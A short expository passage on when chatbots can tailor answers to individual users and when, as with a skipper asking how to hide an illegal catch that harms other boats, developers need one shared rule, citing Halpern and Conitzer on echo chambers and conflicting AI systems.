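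A fishery has only one catch limit, but a chatbot can present several views, let users choose among them, or learn what each user prefers. It can tell a student who mentions a low family income about the Pell Grant without telling everyone else. For many questions, developers therefore don't need to combine preferences, and forcing everyone to accept one compromise would be a mistake. Halpern and colleagues warn, though, that personalised answers may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think.

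Tailoring an AI's answers to each user doesn't work when other people bear the consequences. If a skipper asks a chatbot how to hide an illegal catch, the skipper's preferences can't settle whether it should help, because illegal fishing would deplete the stock that other boats rely on. Developers need one rule for such requests, and have to decide whose objections count. Conitzer and colleagues add that a national government may want one system for all its citizens, and that separate AI systems built for rival groups could come into conflict with each other.
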